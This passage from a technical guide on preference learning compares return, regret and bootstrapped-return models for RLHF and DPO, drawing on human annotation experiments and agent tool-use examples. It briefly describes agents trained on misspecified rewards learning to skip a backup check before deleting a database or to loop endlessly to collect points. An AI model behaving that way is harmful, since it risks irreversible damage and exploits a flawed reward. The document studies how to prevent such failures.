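The second method works with either kind of annotator. If the annotators followed return, a reward model that reads the tool results can learn that a correct answer is worth 10 points more than a wrong one, however the agent reached it. The agent then tries both searching and guessing many times with live tools, so the luck averages out. If the annotators followed regret, the reward model scores every search 7 points above every guess, which leads to the same policy. But a reward model that reads only the agent's own text has the same problem as DPO, because it can't distinguish a successful search from a failed one.

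Xiong and colleagues propose correcting DPO itself by training a second network to estimate values. They would use it to calculate the luck in each run, then add the difference in luck between the two runs to the comparison as a margin. For the failed search and the lucky guess, the margin would be −17 points. The loss could then account for the annotators' preference for the guess without making guessing more likely. Xiong and colleagues left this method to future research.

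Other methods change what the labels compare. *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (2025) applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs of single actions that start from the same input. This avoids luck only if the label reflects how good each action was expected to be before its result came back. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) collects preferences between two complete interactions, such as whole conversations. Comparing complete interactions removes the difference in end values, but people can still prefer one conversation because the conversation partner happened to be more cooperative.

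### Reducing the luck in a comparison

The most direct remedy is to repeat each run and average the scores. With four runs of each option, the guess gets more correct answers than the search in only 0.25% of comparisons, down from 2% with a single run, and ties fall from 26% to under 2%. The repeats should start just after the decision being compared, with the agent's choice held fixed. Restarting from the prompt would let the agent choose differently each time, so the average would describe the agent's general behaviour.

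As with sampled continuations, close decisions need many more repeats. With success rates of 90% and 80%, it takes about 100 runs of each option to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the gap. The developer should also average the scores before comparing them, because averaging the annotators' votes on single pairs again gives the misleading 85%.

Replaying recorded tool results takes fewer resources. If both agents make the same search and then write different answers, replay gives them the same page, so neither benefits from a better result. The recorded result still depends partly on chance, though. An agent that trains only on a recording in which the search failed learns to guess, so each prompt needs several recordings. Some actions, such as issuing a refund, also change the state that later calls depend on and may be impossible to undo, so replaying them requires a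 copy of the system that the developer can reset.

Developers can also show annotators each decision before its result, together with the tool's past success rate. Telling people to ignore outcomes is unlikely to be enough, since many participants in the medical studies already believed they should. For model judges, the wording of the instruction matters. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found that models used less knowledge from after a given date when told explicitly to use only earlier information than when told to imagine it was that date.

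Nakayashiki also tested two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Adding a short question about whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and allowing lessons to recommend no change, reduced them to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

A judge can assess an agent's decisions only if it sees them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with no randomness, inserted single mistakes into correct runs and replayed the rest of each run. One mistake was to issue a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. When the customer happened to be eligible for a full refund, the result and the reply were the same as in the correct run, even though the agent had taken a risk by not checking.

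A model judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with one of the four types of mistake that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all of these mistakes and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply, and rarely flagged unfounded promises that the agent had added.

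### Rewarding outcomes or decisions

Users want the right answer, and outcomes are often easier to check than the quality of a decision. Outcomes can also correct annotators' mistaken beliefs. Suppose the search tool has broken and now succeeds only once in 10 attempts, but annotators still think it works 9 times in 10. If they label runs by which decision they think was better, they will keep favouring the search, but average outcomes will show that guessing, which succeeds 2 times in 10, is now better.

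Judging decisions against a fixed procedure can also penalize sensible alternatives. Mohammadi wrote a rule requiring the support agent to follow the standard order of steps. It caught every mistake of the type it targeted and raised no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. But when a real agent did the job, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed.

Rare disasters are the best argument for rewarding good decisions rather than good outcomes. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by checking a backup before deleting a database, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 points if it skips the check. Skipping loses 10 points on average, 9 more than checking, so its regret is 9. In 99.9% of pairs, however, nothing goes wrong and the agent that skipped the check has a return 1 point higher. Annotators who judge by return therefore prefer skipping 73% of the time,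 and DPO trains the agent to skip.

Training the reward model live may not solve this problem. The disaster seldom appears in the data, and when it does, annotators' choices are little guide to its size, because the logistic formula gives a probability of almost 100% whether the lead is 20 points or 10,000. If the reward model learns a loss of only 20 points, skipping the check appears to lose 0.02 points on average, far less than running it does. For irreversible actions like this one, annotators should judge the decision before they see the result, and the developer should estimate the size of the possible loss from a source other than pairwise choices.

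## Choosing a preference model and wording the question

When a pair fails a check, the right preference model depends on how the annotators judged the pair, which can't be worked out with algebra. The most direct human evidence comes from people who watched a small vehicle move around a grid.

### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues collected their dataset on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants watched a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Participants learned these amounts by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. They could choose one path, say the two were equally good, or answer "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and excluded people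 who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a path that hit a sheep. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate the return and regret of every path and see which predicted people's choices better. A model that gives every choice a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. The return model's loss was 0.62 and the regret model's was 0.57, which means that on a typical pair they gave the person's actual choice probabilities of about 54% and 57%. The regret model fitted better, but both models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

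The values of the start and end states also affected people's preferences, separately from the reward. Among pairs whose returns differed by the same amount, people tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more (a correlation of at least 0.3).

Every move on this grid had only one possible result, so a path's negated regret always equalled its change in expected return. The dataset therefore can't show whether people were judging the driver's decisions or their results.

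### Getting people to follow a chosen model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the preference model that an algorithm assumes. In each experiment, a control group judged paths without any treatment, and each of the other groups received a treatment meant to move its choices towards one model.

The first treatment displayed numbers beside each path. One group saw the path's score so far. Another saw the best score possible from the start, the best score still possible after the path, and the difference between them, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use the numbers, and all groups answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?"

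The second treatment trained participants to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", which adds what the van could still earn. They practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and then judged 50 new pairs without help. A follow-up experiment trained people on the delivery grid but tested them on a different one, with a spaceship and new rewards.

The third treatment changed only the question:

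- No influence: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Towards return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Towards regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers repeated this experiment on the grid with random tunnel exits, where regret and change in expected return differ. They asked one group the decision-making question and another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a question meant to favor change in expected return.

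The table shows how often people chose the path that the target model ranks higher. The last column gives the result of testing whether the treatment made the choices more probable under that model.

| Treatment | Target model | People in treated group | Match without treatment | Match with treatment | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Return | 39 | 48.6% | 75.3% | p < 0.01 |
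| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, same grid | Return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, same grid | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, new grid | Return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, new grid | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | None |
| Question | Return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | p < 0.05 |
| Question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | None |
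| Question, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | None |
| Question, tunnels | Regret | 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | None |

The untreated groups had 42 people in the first experiment and 9 or 10 in the others. On every grid without tunnels, their choices matched regret more often than return, as in the 2022 dataset. This left less room for a treatment to raise the match with regret. With tunnels, the choices of the ten untreated people matched regret and change in expected return about equally often, so they give little evidence about which better describes human judgement.

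Training people to use regret failed on the new grid, probably because it was tiring. They rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for people trained to use return. They also felt less able to work out the number they had learned, but they agreed more with the rule itself (6.6 versus 4.8 out of 7). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it, but they have not tested this.

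Unexpectedly, asking which path to "start with" did not significantly move people towards change in expected return, but did move them towards regret (p < 0.05). With this many comparisons, the result could easily be chance, or people may have read the question as being about choosing a plan. Either way, a developer can't assume that a question has the effect its author intended.

The effects are less certain than their significance levels suggest. The tests treat each choice as independent, although each person made about 50. The training groups answered a question that named the number they had learned, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the measured effect of training includes the effect of the new wording. When the researchers displayed numbers, the groups judged different pairs. More than 40% of the treated groups' pairs, but only 21% of the untreated group's, came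 from a second batch in which one path ended early.

Many participants also failed the comprehension and attention checks. The researchers removed 33 of 60 people from the first question experiment. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the untreated and return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people left in each group may therefore have differed in more than their treatment.

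The researchers also learned reward functions from each dataset and checked how often these led to nearly optimal driving. Treated data usually did better, including in two cases where the choices had hardly moved towards regret. But training for return on the same grid did worse, and results were mixed for the decision-making question with tunnels. The researchers judged these comparisons from graphs, without a statistical test.

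### From grids to text

Participants on the grid could see the goal and knew how many points everything was worth, whereas annotators reading a half-finished essay have no agreed scores. Developers can't show annotators the essay's regret, because if they could calculate it, they wouldn't need the annotators' preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested new questions partly because people may find a concept like partial return hard to apply to a language model's output.

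Most annotation guidelines for text ask which response is "better", a word that could refer to the result so far, the likely final result or the quality of the decisions. In the grid experiments, even asking directly about results or decisions changed people's answers by about 10 percentage points at most. A developer should therefore not expect rewording the question to fix a dataset.

Displaying information influenced people more. In text, the closest equivalents are a sampled continuation, the rest of a conversation or a search tool's past success rate. These show annotators what they would otherwise have to guess. These substitutes may not produce the 20- to 27-point shifts seen on the grid, because those participants saw the exact quantity that the target model uses.

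People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their judgements because they believed their answers would train an AI system. An annotator who wants to teach a chatbot to ask more questions might choose a response that asks one even when a direct answer seemed better. Preference models based only on return or regret don't account for this.

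### What the wrong model costs

If annotators judge responses by regret but the developer fits a return model, the fitted reward is an advantage. As with scores added up over a conversation, this is harmless if the advantages are exact and the annotators understand the task, but errors in the fit can cause problems.

On the delivery grid, the main drawback of fitting return was that it needed more data. Knox and colleagues split their human preferences into training sets of different sizes. When each set had about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the return model. With 181 or more, both models always did. But the return model's success depended on a second batch of comparisons, collected solely to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving.

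The return model was not enough on its own, because comparing segments of equal length doesn't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. If that constant turns a loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 1 point, the trained agent avoids the goal forever to keep collecting points. The same change does alter the regret model's predictions, because the shortest route is no longer the best one.

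Fitting a regret model to preferences based on return can also go badly wrong. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two states, one good and one bad. Staying in the good state loses, say, 0.01 points per step, and moving from it to the bad state loses nothing. Every step taken from the bad state loses 1 point. People who compare single steps by return slightly prefer moving to the bad state over staying in the good one. A developer who assumes this preference reflects advantage concludes that moving is also better in the long run. The resulting agent keeps leaving the good state and loses at least half a point per step on average, when it could have lost 0.01.

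The regret model is also harder to fit, because the best possible values change with each candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a set of policies prepared in advance, which was slower than fitting return and made the loss unstable. They argue that this difficulty doesn't justify staying with return, since researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations made great progress on a similar problem.

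### When annotators hold false beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy object to the regret model because developers often want AI for tasks where people don't know the best decision. They propose fitting bootstrapped return instead:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \Sigma_\sigma r + V(s_n).$$

Here $V$ is whatever the annotator believes about the future, right or wrong. The developer learns $r$ and $V$ together from the comparisons, then trains the agent on $r$ alone.

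In their example of a robot looking for treasure, some annotators wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right. If they judge by regret, they give a move into the left wall credit as a shortcut, even if the clip shows the robot staying where it was. A developer who knows the real grid, and assumes that the annotators do too, can explain their choices only by inferring that the left edge is rewarding. The trained robot then goes to the left edge and stays there.

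If the same people judge by bootstrapped return, they add the reward shown in the clip to the value they expect from the state where it ends. Comparisons of many different paths can separate the reward from that expected value. The left edge then gets a high value, which reflects the annotators' beliefs, but no extra reward.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but only one believed the grid wrapped around. Their choices differed, yet the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, and more when the values were large. Comparing only paths that ended in the same place was faster because the end values cancelled out.

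The next table gives their results for each combination of how people choose and what the developer assumes. "Yes" means that, with unlimited suitable data, the learned reward reflects what people want. The middle row assumes that the agent knows how the environment works.

| People choose by | Developer fits return | Developer fits regret | Developer fits bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Yes | No | Yes |
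| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the other models in every row. It can set $V$ to zero everywhere whether people follow return or regret, and if they follow regret, it can then learn advantages as though they were rewards. But it doesn't prevent errors when people judge by regret and misunderstand the task, because their misunderstanding already affects how they judge each move.

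The "no" in the bottom left applies even to annotators whose beliefs are correct. Suppose one action earns nothing and leads to a state worth 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. The first has a bootstrapped return of 1 and the second of −0.5, so people choose the first 82% of the time. With enough such pairs, a return model learns that the first action earns the higher reward.

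Some of Knox and colleagues' earlier arguments for regret answer this criticism. Many methods that learn from demonstrations also assume that people know roughly what good behavior looks like. In the delivery grid, the best route was hard to find from most positions, yet regret still predicted choices better than return did. They also prove that, with enough comparisons, choices based on regret always reveal which decisions are best, even if people never make random errors. Choices based on return sometimes don't, as in the gamble with a prize of 11 or 9.

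These arguments show that regret has advantages over return, but not that it is better than bootstrapped return. We can't use the human data to choose between regret and bootstrapped return either. The two models make identical predictions when people's beliefs are correct, each move has only one possible result and both paths start in the same place. The participants had learned how the grid worked, and the researchers removed those who misunderstood it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave bootstrapped return to future work, and Marklund and Van Roy tested it only on simulated choices.

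For text, the safest course is to allow for false beliefs without assuming that annotators have them. But a high score for an opening could mean either that it has already received reward or that people expect it to receive reward later. The developer can rule out the first reading by assigning all the reward at the end-of-text token and setting the value of finished text to zero. Comparisons of unfinished text then affect only $V$, and comparisons of complete responses determine the reward. A false belief about how A will continue affects only $V$, which later training doesn't use.

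### A model between return and regret

*SP3O*, a method for training directly on comparisons of short segments, makes a weaker demand on annotators. They need not know the best continuation, only roughly how well the system they are watching will do if it carries on. For a segment of $L$ steps, the assumed score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1} \hat{Q}(s_L, a_L).$$

The first part is the discounted reward before the last step. $\hat{Q}$ is the annotator's estimate of all the reward the current policy will earn from the last step onwards, and it may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. The paper places this model between return and regret because it includes the future but assumes less knowledge than regret does. It amounts to bootstrapped return with a limit on the annotator's error.

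Short segments give more comparisons for the same amount of viewing, but each comparison depends heavily on the annotator's guess. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guess has a weight of 0.96 in a 5-step segment and 0.61 in a 50-step segment. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the amount of material the annotator could view. This result depends on discounting. Text normally has no discount, so the guess keeps its full weight regardless of segment length.

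The experiments also included a language model that learned to write less toxic text. *SP3O* split the model's continuations into sentences and compared the sentences, including ones from different continuations. Two sentences from different continuations can differ in both start and end value. As the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, this method reduced toxicity faster, while two methods that compared whole continuations became slower.

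No human took part in any of these experiments. In the robot tasks, the simulated annotator's estimate came from the rewards that actually followed, so it was far more accurate than a person's would be. In the language task, a toxicity classifier scored each sentence. Toxicity is usually visible in the sentence itself, so the results may not extend to qualities that depend on how a response ends.

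### Testing your own annotators

A developer can find out how annotators judge by starting with pairs that pass all three checks and then breaking one condition at a time. The developer uses the passing pairs to measure the score gaps and to confirm that people choose as consistently as the logistic formula predicts.

The table uses pairs from the earlier examples. Each number is the predicted probability that people choose the first item.

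| Condition broken | Pair | Return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Complete responses B1 and A2 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Both finished | Openings A and B | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Same prompt | Best article summary and best transcript summary | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No chance events | A finished run whose search succeeded and one whose search failed | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 | 0.5 |

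The openings distinguish return from the other two models, and the searches do the same for regret. The summaries are less decisive because return can also explain an even split.

For the openings, the question is how many people the developer needs to tell 0.731 from 0.5. The usual formula for testing one proportion gives

$$n = \left( \frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.731 \times 0.269}}{0.731 - 0.5} \right)^2 \approx 34.3,$$

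which rounds up to 35 comparisons. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting surprises in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. Both directions matter here, because people who expect a careless writer to continue may prefer B. With 35 comparisons, the developer can reject an even split if at least 24 favor the same opening. Because people come in whole numbers, the exact chance of detecting the preference is 79%.

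The calculation assumes that the 35 choices are independent, which is easiest to ensure by asking 35 people once each. If each person instead judges five similar pairs, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 40% more comparisons, or 49. The calculation also assumes that the gap is 1 point. A gap of 0.5 lowers the predicted probability to 0.622 and raises the number of comparisons needed to 129. If people answer at random 10% of the time, the original test needs 43 comparisons.

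A nonsignificant result does not prove that people follow return. If 18 of 35 choose A, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 68%, which excludes the regret prediction of 73%. But if 22 choose A, the interval runs from about 47% to 79% and excludes neither model's prediction, so the developer needs more data.

Thirty-five answers about one pair also describe only that pair. A better test uses many pairs with similar gaps, drawn from the kind of text the dataset contains, and shows the responses in each pair in random order. Having some people judge several pairs helps detect a mix of annotators who follow return and annotators who follow regret. If half follow each, about 62% of all choices favor A, which could also happen if everyone had the same weaker preference.

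The same design can test a new wording of the question. The developer randomly assigns people to the old or new wording and shows both groups the same pairs. This comparison takes more people than comparing one group with a known 50%. Each group needs about 70 people to distinguish 0.731 from 0.5.

### Which model to use

If the budget allows, changing the data so that return and regret agree is better than choosing a model, because a mistake about annotators' psychology then does no harm. Otherwise, it is safer to add a term to the model for whatever differs between the segments than to assume that the term is zero. The term can be an offset for each prompt or an estimated value for each ending. But if the difference is due to luck, the developer has to decide whether to reward good results or good decisions.

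The wordings in the table adapt the grid questions to text and need a pilot test before use. No wording can make up for information that annotators lack. Where the table gives two wordings, the developer should use one throughout, because mixing them would combine two standards in a single score.

| Type of comparison | What still differs | Recommended model or change to the data | Wording for annotators |
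|---|---|---|---|
| Complete responses to one prompt | Nothing beyond return | Return model | "Which response is better?" |
| Responses to different prompts | Start value | Compare responses to the same prompt. Otherwise fit an offset for each prompt. | For return: "Which response is more valuable, however difficult its prompt was?" For regret: "Which response comes closer to the best possible answer to its own prompt?" |
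| Unfinished responses | End value | Finish both responses. Otherwise add an estimated end value to the return. | "If this model finishes both responses, which will turn out better?" Show sample continuations. |
| Next steps from the same partial solution | End value | Choose between labels for correctness and labels for promise. Do not reward every step with its full value. | For correctness: "Is this step correct?" For promise: "After which step is this model more likely to reach the right answer?" |
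| Single replies in a conversation | Value of later turns | Continue both conversations to the end. Otherwise estimate the later value with realistic simulated users. | "Which conversation served the user better overall?" Ask after showing both in full. |
| Finished agent runs with unpredictable tools | Luck | To reward results, train a reward model that reads tool results, and average over repeated runs. To reward decisions, use the regret model. | For results: "Which run produced the better result?" For decisions: "Given what the agent knew, which decision was better?" Hide the result. |
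| Unfinished agent runs with unpredictable tools | End value and luck | Finish the runs, then treat them as in the row above. | Use the wording for finished runs. |
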